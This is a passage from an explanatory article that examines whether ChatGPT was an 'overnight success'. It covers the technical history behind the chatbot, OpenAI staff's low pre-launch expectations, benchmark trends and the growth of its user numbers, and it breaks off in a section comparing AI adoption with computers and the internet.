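# Public perception of AI progress: the "overnight success" of ChatGPT and the gap between insider and outsider views

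## What the overnight-success story claims

ChatGPT is a chat assistant that responds to questions and requests in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it free of charge on 30 November 2022, and for much of the public, artificial intelligence (AI) seemed to begin that day. People who built or studied such systems had watched earlier versions improve for years. Since then, the two groups have often disagreed about what AI can already do, how quickly it is improving and whether to welcome the results.

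According to the overnight-success story, AI suddenly became capable when ChatGPT was released. Whether this is true matters because people's beliefs about how AI developed influence their expectations of its future. Someone who thinks the ability arrived in one day has no earlier progress to extrapolate from. They could expect another leap at any time or assume the first was a one-off, with little basis for choosing between them.

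### One story, three claims

In the usual telling, AI was a matter for specialists and science fiction until 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released a chatbot without fanfare, and within days everyone was talking to it. An Italian anniversary piece, Sky TG24's *IA, ChatGPT ha compiuto 4 anni* (2026), says that almost nobody spoke of AI before then, at least judging by Google searches, and that the world's approach to it changed for good from that day. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *30 листопада 2022* (2026) adds that no analyst anywhere could have foreseen the scale of what was coming. In India, NDTV's *ChatGPT के 4 साल पूरे* (2026) says hardly anyone imagined the chatbot would become part of daily life so quickly.

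Corrections to the overnight-success story appeared almost as early as the story itself. By February 2023, West Virginia University (2023) was advising readers who thought ChatGPT was an overnight success to look at the history. A Chapman University library guide blames breathless media coverage for the impression that the tools came out of nowhere, and traces some of the underlying technology to the Second World War. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) attributes the chatbot to seven years of development work at OpenAI.

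Both the tellers and the correctors tend to treat the story as a single claim. It contains three, and each can be true or false without the others:

- The capability claim: AI systems could do far more at the end of November 2022 than they could shortly before.
- The attention claim: the public began to notice, search for and talk about AI far more than it had.
- The surprise claim: nobody saw it coming, inside the field or outside it.

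Sky TG24's evidence is Google searches, which measure only attention. The Ukrainian and Indian pieces are about how fast the chatbot spread. Even if nobody foresaw that, somebody may well have foreseen what the software would be able to do. Those who correct the story likewise have evidence for only part of their case, since seven years of development work count against a sudden jump in capability but don't show that the public was paying attention.

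### From the transformer to GPT-4

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. ChatGPT writes by adding a likely word to the text, running the model again on the result, and repeating. Engineers train such a model on a very large body of writing, adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that its predictions get closer to the words that follow in the text.

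*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, June 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that OpenAI's models use. The team was working on machine translation, mostly at Google. Earlier networks processed a sentence word by word, and each step depended on the one before. A transformer relates all the words of a passage to one another directly, so many calculations can run at once. The team trained its larger translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

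On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a much larger version of the design with 1.5 billion parameters. It had been trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, but it could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledges that getting a good sample took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The company held back the full model for fear of misuse and released smaller versions in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that Adam King launched a web page the same year where people could try the released versions. The public could therefore use a GPT model more than three years before ChatGPT.

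OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented it as the latest in a series of models that had already grown from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion by 2020. A user could get GPT-3 to do a new task by typing some examples, usually 10 to 100 in the team's tests, and letting the model continue the pattern. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to programmers, rather than the general public, through an API, which let their software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. Outsiders had to request access to what OpenAI (2020) called a private beta. By March 2021 more than 300 applications used GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), and presumably some of the people using them didn't know that a large language model was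 involved. OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list in November 2021, opening the API to developers in the countries it supported.

GPT-3 learned to continue text, so it did not necessarily do what the text asked. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the company asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and the model produced similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a March 2022 paper on the same work, opens with the observation that making models bigger does not in itself make them better at following a user's intent.

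Instruction tuning helped. This is further training that makes a language model do what a user asks instead of just continuing a text. OpenAI paid people to write good answers to sample requests, and then to rank several of the model's own answers from best to worst. It used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that this second model scored highly. When given the moon request, the resulting model, InstructGPT, began to explain that people went to the moon. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API on 27 January 2022, after testing them there for more than a year.

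ChatGPT followed ten months later. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods but with conversations added to the data. It was built on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had announced another model in that series, text-davinci-003. On launch day, VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) led with the gossip at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference then meeting in New Orleans, where people were already talking about GPT-4. That model came out in March 2023 (Mad.gr, *Το ChatGPT γιορτάζει 4 χρόνια*, 2026).

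### What the dates do to the claims

Whether the capability claim fits this chronology depends on what "capability" means. If it means what a skilled user can get out of the best available model, much of it existed before November 2022, and developers could pay to use it. If it means what an untrained person gets on the first attempt, it did change for that person on 30 November, because until that week people had to reach the better models through an interface for programmers.

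*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's own account of instruction tuning, leans toward the gradual reading. The company suggests that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out, since it took less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training. OpenAI offers this as one way of thinking about its own work, and a sceptic can fairly reply that an ability hardly anyone can bring out is not worth much. ChatGPT also differed from InstructGPT in more than its chat window. When OpenAI gave both models a prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT accepted the premise, while ChatGPT objected that he had died in 1506. One example chosen by the company promoting the product doesn't show how large the improvement was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not oversell ChatGPT. He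 called it an early demo on the day of its release and, four years later, a clumsy preview in a post reported in Semana's *ChatGPT cumple cuatro años* (2026).

The claim about attention looks better supported, though "almost nobody" is too strong. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described wide media discussion and public amazement and concern when GPT-2 appeared in February 2019. Some testimony does support a change after 2022. In South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT one year on* (2023), the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni said that business audiences used to ask her what artificial intelligence was, and that a year later they were asking whether it would take over the world. Business audiences may not represent the wider public, but her account is easy to believe.

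The claim that ChatGPT came as a surprise can refer to its abilities or its popularity. Many people in the field expected language models to keep getting better. In 2019, OpenAI had listed more capable dialogue agents among the likely uses of such models. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, February 2021) reported a discussion of GPT-3 in which several participants were optimistic that the gains from size would continue well beyond it. But OpenAI staff have said that ChatGPT's popularity surprised them, as the programmer Willison (2025) recalls. Axios' *How ChatGPT became the next big thing* (2023) reported that the program's sophistication also surprised some experts.

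### Who counts as an insider

An insider here is someone who builds or studies advanced AI systems, while an outsider knows AI through the news, everyday products or occasional use. These labels are convenient, but they hide large differences within each group. Laboratory staff may have used a model months before its release. Academic researchers usually get it when everybody else does, but they can read the technical papers. Policy experts may know the laws and the companies well without ever having trained a model. Among people with no professional connection to AI, someone who works with a chat assistant all day has little in common with someone who has tried it twice or never. Some people who think they have never used a model may have done so unknowingly through one of those 300 applications.

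These groups disagree with one another, as Howard's post illustrates. OpenAI thought GPT-2 was powerful enough to withhold, while many academic language-processing researchers replied that it was nothing special and that the press should leave it alone. What "insiders thought" that week therefore depended on which insiders were asked.

A person can also be an insider on one subject and an outsider on another. An engineer who trains language models knows things about next year's systems that a schoolteacher can't know. But the teacher has seen what students do with a chat assistant the night before an essay is due, which the engineer knows about only from anecdotes and the news. So a claim about what insiders expect should specify both the group and the subject they were asked about.

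### Awareness, speed and evaluation

"The gap between insiders and outsiders" is also several gaps. In an invented example, Marta is a bookkeeper who tried a free chat assistant in early 2023, caught it making up a tax rule and has not opened one since. An interviewer asks her and a group of AI researchers the same questions.

Marta says no AI system today can write a small working computer program from a plain description, but the researchers say this is already possible. This is an awareness gap, a difference in knowing what AI systems can already do. Marta expects AI to be able to do most of a bookkeeper's job by 2045, while the researchers expect this by 2032. This is a speed gap, a difference in how fast they expect AI to progress. They also have an evaluation gap, because Marta thinks AI's effects will be mostly bad and the researchers think they will be mostly good.

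The interviewer then asks Marta whether AI is moving too fast, and she says yes. This is consistent with her forecast of slower progress than the researchers expect, because "too fast" compares the pace she expects with the pace she would like. If she thinks her trade needs until 2060 to adjust, then her forecast of 2045 is fifteen years too soon for her, even though it is thirteen years later than the researchers' date. A headline writer who takes "AI is moving too fast" to mean that the public expects rapid progress has confused what people want with what they expect.

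Someone who believes that a chat assistant never makes mistakes also has an awareness gap, as real as Marta's, but overestimates the technology. Closing one gap may also widen another. If Marta saw what current systems do, she would probably answer the programming question correctly and might bring her forecast forward, but she may well like the prospect less than before, which would leave her further from the insiders' mood.

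Expertise also carries different weight on each of the three questions. Anyone can settle the programming question by running a test. The forecast can't be checked yet, so a researcher's date is still a guess, though a better-informed one. Whether the results are good depends partly on who loses a job and how much one minds. Researchers have no special authority on that question, and some of them have a financial interest.

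Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each has a weakness. Testimony from the people who made ChatGPT can show what they expected, but they mostly gave it after the product had succeeded. Dated test scores and records of access can show whether capability jumped, but not what anyone believed. Content analysis, the systematic coding of what texts contain, can establish what the news printed but not how readers interpreted it. For example, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles from the six months on either side of the launch.

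Repeated cross-sectional surveys, which ask a new sample the same question each time, and panel surveys, which return to the same people, can both detect changes in opinion, but neither easily shows why opinion changed. Survey experiments get closer to causes by giving randomly chosen respondents different information before they answer, though the setting is unlike the way people normally read the news. Matched surveys, which put identical questions to experts and the public, measure the gaps between them most directly, provided one accepts the choice of experts. Scored forecasts show who was right, but only on questions whose dates have passed. Reports of single episodes can show in detail how two groups came to see the same system differently, but not how often that happens.

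## What the makers of ChatGPT expected before its release

OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. For most of 2022 its staff doubted that people would want a general-purpose chatbot, and once the company decided to launch one, it allowed about two weeks for the remaining work. The staff's expectations are relevant to the overnight-success story's claim that nobody saw ChatGPT coming. They knew the software better than anyone else, but that gave them no special insight into how the public would respond to it.

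### From shelved prototype to two-week sprint

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a project from December 2021 that could search the internet and write answers. *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (The Verge, 2024), which draws on interviews with four people who worked on the product, reports that the team liked WebGPT's conversational format and connected a similar one to GPT-3.5 under the working name "Chat with GPT-3.5". Kahn (2023), in Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*, gives a more technical motive, which was the difficulty of getting GPT-3 to do what users wanted. In a conversation, people's replies show whether the model has understood them, and engineers can train the model on that feedback. The chatbot was therefore at first a way to improve OpenAI's language models.

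OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told Kahn that testers weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to ChatGPT about. The company then tried building expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. According to a February 2023 Forbes report that Willison quotes, OpenAI shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022. It resumed the project in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on among staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had raised interest in AI.

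Staff disagreed about when to release ChatGPT. There was a good case for waiting to build it on GPT-4, a more capable model already in development. Two researchers, Christina Kim and Liam Fedus, told The Verge that some colleagues also wanted to launch something more polished, having watched other companies' chatbots fail. Others worried that a competitor would launch first. By Kim's and Fedus's account, John Schulman, another founder, cast the deciding vote for an early release, with Altman's support. This is compatible with Business Insider's report, citing the New York Times, that Altman approved the launch about two weeks before it happened. Schulman had left for a competitor, Anthropic, by the time Kim and Fedus gave him the credit, so they had little reason to flatter him.

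The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Kim said most of the system already existed but nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities. The staff spent much of the two weeks trying to provoke it into unsafe behaviour.

OpenAI's launch announcement called ChatGPT a "research preview". In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, says the company saw ChatGPT as an early look at a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and wanted public feedback to help fix its flaws. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI told employees not to present the release as a product launch, and that some of them feared the company was rushing out something unfinished. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't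 notice the launch, according to a passage that Willison (2023) quotes. Employees later put the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers.

### What the staff guessed

In a Slack poll, most OpenAI employees who took part guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When somebody suggested a million, colleagues called this wildly optimistic, The Verge reports. The passage Willison quotes describes a betting pool on the first week, in which nobody guessed more than 100,000. These may have been separate contests, or one of the accounts may be wrong about the top guess. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. If the Slack poll was also about the first week, most of the guesses were too low by a factor of at least 20.

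Brockman also had low expectations. The day before the launch, he told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times report cited by Business Insider.

The team had reasons for its guesses. It saw chatbots as an unremarkable area of machine learning with no successful precedents, and OpenAI's own demonstration had flopped a few months earlier. Kim recalls that the team expected either indifference or contempt.

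The company's conduct fits the guesses and is more persuasive than anything its executives said later. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, told The Verge that he would not have wanted to ship it just before a holiday week if he had known how big it would be. He had planned to release it and look at the results after the break. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco slept, and Fedus says the team realized only the next day that something large had happened. If the company had expected a hit, it would presumably have arranged for more computers and picked another week.

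These guesses were all about how many people outside the company would care about ChatGPT. The staff already knew, or thought they knew, what it could do.

### The same test, remembered two ways

Most of what OpenAI's staff have said about their expectations dates from after ChatGPT succeeded and is influenced by hindsight. Brockman told Kahn in January 2023 that testers hadn't embraced the chatbot as the company had hoped. But six weeks later, Fedus told Heaven that the private beta had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy it, and Schulman said the testers had positive impressions.

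Some figures on early use came out in 2024. The team had shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members, and Turley emailed each of them every day. Fedus recalls that about a tenth of them, or five people, used the chatbot daily. Two of Kim's friends, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. According to The Verge, the team only later came to see this use as a sign of staying power. If ChatGPT had failed, people would now cite the same five daily users as evidence that the failure was predictable. The interviewees may have had different groups of testers in mind, but hindsight is enough to explain the contrast.

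Altman's recollection has a similar problem. In mid-January 2023, he told an audience of investors and journalists that he would have expected everything to be about a tenth as large. A tenth of a million users is 100,000, which would have matched the highest bet in the pool. Perhaps he was more hopeful than his staff, but unlike their bets, his estimate came six weeks after the launch.

OpenAI's executives also had a financial incentive to describe ChatGPT's success as accidental. Accidental popularity attracts investors because it suggests that the demand is real and the company didn't have to buy it. Microsoft's new investment of up to $10 billion became public in the same week as Kahn's article, and venture capital firms were competing to buy shares held by the company's executives, employees and founders. OpenAI needed the money. Documents that Fortune saw projected revenue of just under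 $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million. Kahn raises the possibility that the fundraising influenced the timing of the release, which would mean that somebody at the company had hoped for more than a few thousand likes. OpenAI denied that fundraising influenced the timing.

The many articles about what OpenAI expected rely on fewer witnesses than their number suggests. Brockman is the source for both the failed beta test in Kahn's account and the forecast of 5,000 likes. Nolan's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'* reports his much-repeated remark to Forbes that "none of us were that enamored" by the chatbot. That can't be quite right, since Schulman pushed for the release and says he expected ChatGPT to gain a following, though a far smaller one than it got. *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (Yao, 2023) describes how, by March 2023, Brockman was telling an audience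 at SXSW, a festival in Texas, about the link between ChatGPT and Amazon reviews, a link that is easier to draw in hindsight.

### How far ChatGPT differed from the API models

Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT's raw abilities, as measured by standard tests, did not differ substantially from those of the earlier models, but that people found it easier to access and use. He said it was better at inferring what they meant, and they could reach the answer they wanted by going back and forth with it.

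Jan Leike, who led the team working to make OpenAI's models do what users want, agreed that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than the company's existing models. He said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Yet he called the change in the model's behaviour "amazing progress", and thought this was what the public had noticed. Fedus said the company hadn't wanted to oversell a close relative of InstructGPT as a big advance, though the conversations added to its training data turned out to make a large difference.

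Leike's "almost a year" fits InstructGPT, but text-davinci-003, the API model closest to ChatGPT, came out only two days before ChatGPT's launch. VentureBeat reported at the time that it could handle more complex instructions than its predecessors and write better long texts. OpenAI had trained it on people's preferences, while its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had only been trained to imitate good answers. A developer who knew only the older models would therefore have found ChatGPT a bigger improvement than Leike implies, though it would have seemed smaller to anyone who had tried text-davinci-003 that Monday.

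The makers of ChatGPT had a reason to play down how new it was, even though a company raising billions usually wants its software to sound new. Agarwal told Heaven that OpenAI hadn't regarded ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and the company considered it safe enough. Schulman reasoned in the same way about the model's tendency to make things up. He thought ChatGPT should be ready to release as long as it did this less than the models already available. If ChatGPT had been a great leap, two weeks of preparation would look reckless. Because the claim that little had changed helped to justify the release, it needs support from people who didn't have to justify that decision.

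### Rivals who had similar software

In January 2023 Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, said that ChatGPT was not particularly innovative. His remark alone is weak evidence, because he had a reason to belittle ChatGPT: he worked for a rival that had just had an embarrassing failure with a language model. It carries more weight because Schulman and Leike, OpenAI researchers with commercial reasons to praise ChatGPT, also said a few weeks later that there was little new in its underlying methods. LeCun's remark is consistent with Leike's enthusiasm about how the model behaved, because a product can use familiar methods and still be much better to use.

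The failure of Galactica was one of the things that made OpenAI's staff nervous about launching ChatGPT. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, in November 2022 and withdrew it within days, after it had generated false research. Kim says ChatGPT was also prone to making things up, and Fedus says it "couldn't even do arithmetic". Yet the public rejected Galactica and flocked to ChatGPT within a single month. One plausible explanation is that invented research defeats the purpose of a scientific tool, while someone who asks a chatbot for a poem or a recipe has less to lose. Another is that OpenAI had set low expectations for ChatGPT from the first day. Two cases can't show which mattered more, but they do show how hard it was to predict the public's response from the software.

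Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, which Kahn describes as powerful. The company hesitated to release it because it feared that misuse could damage its reputation. After ChatGPT's success, Google reportedly declared an internal "code red". Kahn cites a New York Times report that Google planned to release 20 new AI products, show a chat version of its search engine within the year and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

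Google's engineers presumably already knew that a computer could hold a conversation. ChatGPT was a threat because so many people wanted to use it, which might hurt the search business that brought in about 60% of Google's revenue. It is harder to say how good Google's LaMDA was by comparison, because outsiders couldn't use it freely. If Google had been less cautious, a different product might have become the overnight success, and sooner.

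### Surprises about the software itself

The people at OpenAI who have spoken about ChatGPT's release were surprised by the public's response, but mostly not by the program itself. Agarwal told Heaven this was because the staff worked on these models so much that they forgot how surprising they could be to outsiders. This is how the awareness gap affects insiders, who lose track of who hasn't heard of an ability they have known about for two years.

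Some of the exceptions come from OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said in October 2023 that when the company made ChatGPT, he hadn't known whether it was any good. According to Business Insider's *We didn't think ChatGPT was very good when we released it* (2023), ChatGPT's factual answers didn't impress him and he worried that people would find it boring. His complaint about accuracy was fair, but he misjudged how much it would matter to users. Turley says that the early users were quite comfortable with the chatbot's limitations and knew to double-check what it told them.

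His case makes the distinction between what a model can do and how many people use it less clear. How useful the model is to someone who isn't an engineer falls between the two, and OpenAI's staff badly misjudged that. If capability means what an untrained person gets out of the system on the first attempt, ChatGPT's capability did surprise its makers.

OpenAI had also failed to predict how people would use GPT-3. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told Kahn that the company had no idea writing software would become one of the model's most popular uses until people started doing it. OpenAI had also feared that people would use GPT-3 mainly for political disinformation, but found them producing advertising spam. Murati cited these surprises as a reason to release products early, since a laboratory can't discover such things by itself. Her argument was convenient for a company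 with a product to release, but in making it she also admitted how little OpenAI could foresee.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had taught Sutskever at the University of Toronto, is the best-known insider from outside OpenAI to change his mind. In 2023 he shortened his estimates of how long AI would take to surpass human intelligence. He also left Google and warned that companies were racing toward danger by building tools like ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023).

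Someone alarmed only by the commercial rush could have given the warning about a race, but Hinton probably shortened his estimates because the systems themselves were better than he had expected by then. A product's popularity would give a researcher reason to bring a forecast forward only if he thought it would draw in money and speed up the work. The launch of ChatGPT doesn't account for all of this, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Hinton, as a Google employee, did not depend on OpenAI's releases to know what language models could do. But he was as much an insider as anyone at OpenAI, and the technology had progressed faster than he expected too.

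## Capability, access and use, measured over time

On 29 November 2022, people outside OpenAI could pay for access to a model closely related to ChatGPT. Two days later, anyone with a web browser in a country OpenAI served could use ChatGPT for free. How much changed in those two days depends on whether one measures what the software could do, how easily people could access it, or how many people used it.

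### Test scores around the launch

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing earns about 25%. The paper that introduced the test reported a score of about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Scores rose by roughly 14 points a year from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and by 16 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. ChatGPT came out between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and made no difference to the trend on this test. Google's U-PaLM had scored 70.7%, slightly higher than GPT-3.5.

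These scores slightly overstate how well the models did in ordinary use, because OpenAI showed them five solved questions before each new one, and people typing a question into ChatGPT don't normally do that. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports 71% for GPT-3.5 under the same conditions but only 63% without the solved questions. So about eight points of GPT-3.5's score, half its distance from GPT-4, depended on including solved questions in the prompt.

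Other tests give a different impression of the same two models. On a simulated bar exam, OpenAI estimates that GPT-3.5 would have placed near the 10th percentile of human candidates and GPT-4 near the 90th. The score rose from 213 to 298 on the exam's 400-point scale. In the writing part of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, both models scored four out of six. A journalist could therefore use OpenAI's table to report either a leap or no progress.

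OpenAI had also forecast part of GPT-4's improvement. Before training finished, it registered predictions of how well the model would do on a set of programming problems, extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Most of the predictions were close, but OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI admits that some abilities remain hard to predict. Still, such extrapolation only works if progress is fairly regular.

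### The small model that people preferred

MMLU doesn't measure whether a model does what the user asked. OpenAI had tested that when it made InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes. Contractors compared different models' answers to the same requests from OpenAI's customers. They preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI tuned a full-sized GPT-3, the contractors preferred its answers to the untuned model's 85% of the time. Putting worked examples before the request helped the untuned model, but it still lost 71% of the comparisons.

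Tuning can make a model far more useful without adding to its knowledge. The small model almost certainly stored less knowledge than the large one, since it had the same design and less than a hundredth of the parameters. Tuning left scores on public tests roughly unchanged, and at first it slightly lowered some of them, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI later found much the same with GPT-4, whose tuned and untuned versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

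Standard tests could miss this because few customer requests resembled them. In one OpenAI sample, about 46% of requests were to write something, and only about 6% were to classify a text or answer a question from one, which are common tasks in academic tests.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Many of the requests came from people already using an early version of InstructGPT, so they may have been the kind it handled well. But OpenAI found that evaluators also preferred the tuned models on requests that customers had sent to the ordinary GPT-3. The contractors who judged the results had also produced the training data, although a separate group who had produced none of it agreed with them at about the same rate. Win rates also don't show how much better an answer was. And usefulness can't be fully separated from knowledge, because a user could reasonably take a model that makes things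 up less often for a better-informed one. When the answer was supposed to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3.

OpenAI put an early InstructGPT on its API in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Widespread use began only with ChatGPT, which suggests that making a model follow instructions was not enough to attract the public.

### Epoch's index

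GPT-4 already answered most MMLU questions correctly, so later models have little room to improve on that test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines scores from nearly 40 benchmarks into a single scale, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method uses the pattern of scores to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how able each model is, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. The scale is set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

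Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-3.5, dated March 2022, a score of 118.6 and GPT-4, dated March 2023, a score of 125.8. The best score therefore rose by 7.2 points in the year that included ChatGPT's launch. That is close to the usual pace before April 2024, which Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts at about 8 points a year.

The gap is larger between InstructGPT, which scored 104.6 in January 2022, and GPT-3.5, which scored 14 points higher less than two months later. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap, and it advises caution with any estimate from before 2023, so the gap may not be real. If it is, OpenAI's models improved sharply eight months before the public noticed anything.

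From April 2024, the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year, almost twice the earlier pace. By this measure, AI progress sped up almost a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. A later analysis by Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this step improved by only 6 points a year. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5.

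Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's measure began growing 40% faster in October 2024 rather than April. The exact month deserves little weight, because Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that its method looks for a single turning point, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

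*General capability*, a critical essay, makes a more basic objection. It compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100, because modelling assumptions set the size of the steps. This is a serious problem for the acceleration, since stretching the upper part of a scale can make steady progress seem to speed up. It matters much less for the launch, because Epoch lists no new record between March 2022 and March 2023, and stretching the scale cannot create one. The November 2023 model of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor in the same family, scored 117.2, slightly below the original GPT-3.5.

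### How people got in

Access has no index, but it widened in clear steps, from the waiting list to the open API and then to ChatGPT.

That last step was a smaller technical change than it sounds. API customers already had the Playground, a web page where they could type a request and read the model's answer without writing code. An ordinary person who had heard of it could probably have used it. But OpenAI aimed the API at developers, whereas ChatGPT was free and meant for anyone. Together, these modest differences turned a developer's tool into a product for the general public.

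### The hundred million

The best-known figure about ChatGPT is the investment bank UBS's estimate that it reached 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, two months after its launch and faster than any earlier consumer application. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) spread the estimate worldwide. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

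UBS relied on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives what seems to be the underlying figure, 123 million unique visitors in a month, up 116% on the month before. Dividing 123 million by 2.16 gives about 57 million, the number of "users" that ITIF reports for December. The users in both months were therefore probably visitors to a web page. The count might include people who found the servers overloaded and left, and it might count someone twice if they came back on a different device.

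Willison (2023) doubted the estimate, noting that Similarweb uses data that some browser extensions collect. He put more trust in a newspaper report citing two people with knowledge of the figures, who said that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day. UBS put the number of different visitors at 13 million a day in January. Every visitor makes at least one visit, so the two daily figures conflict unless they cover different periods or define a visit differently.

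Anonymous sources can be wrong too, and "more than 30 million" allows for a higher figure. But people inside the company could look at its records, while Similarweb had to infer the total from a sample. "Tens of millions" is about as much as the evidence supports for the end of January 2023. Even that is far more than ChatGPT's makers had predicted, since they had mostly expected fewer than 50,000 users.

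### OpenAI's own counts

OpenAI later published weekly figures, a stricter measure because a person who tries the chatbot once and leaves drops out of the count. It reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026.

The doubling time is the time between two counts divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the later count over the earlier one. ChatGPT had its first million users after five days. If it had 100 million eight weeks later, the number doubled about every nine days, or about every twelve if it had 30 million. Weekly users grew from 100 million to 800 million in 23 months, which is three doublings, or one every seven to eight months. The count grew by half from October 2025 to September 2026, and at that pace it would double in about 19 months.

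The early burst of growth therefore matches the impression of an instant event, but it was short. If UBS was right that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, it took another ten months to reach 100 million weekly users. Most of the people who use ChatGPT arrived much later. Of the 800 million weekly users in October 2025, at least 700 million were not among the 100 million weekly users of November 2023.

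ChatGPT added more users per month even as its doubling time lengthened. OpenAI's count rose by about 30 million a month between November 2023 and October 2025, and by about 36 million a month over the following eleven months. By the newspaper's figure, ChatGPT gained about 15 million a month during its famous first two months.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) cites a company figure of more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users for December 2024, close to what steady doubling from 100 million would have produced. The fullest record of growth is in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economic research team with Deming, a Harvard economist. It reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately men, but that gap narrowed dramatically, and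 use grew faster in lower-income countries. Young men in rich countries were therefore more likely than most people to have used ChatGPT in its first months, and journalists writing about its sudden arrival may have had them in mind.

OpenAI benefits from reporting high usage, and outsiders can't audit its counts, though the counts do come from its own records. Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports over 18 billion messages a week from more than 700 million users. That averages about 26 messages per user each week, or fewer than four a day, so many users probably turned to the chatbot only occasionally, as a convenience.

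### Against the computer and the internet

Bick and his co-authors surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They asked about generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, so their figures also include ChatGPT's rivals, such as Google's Gemini. They based their wording on questions the US government had asked about computers since 1984, which allowed a comparison across four decades.

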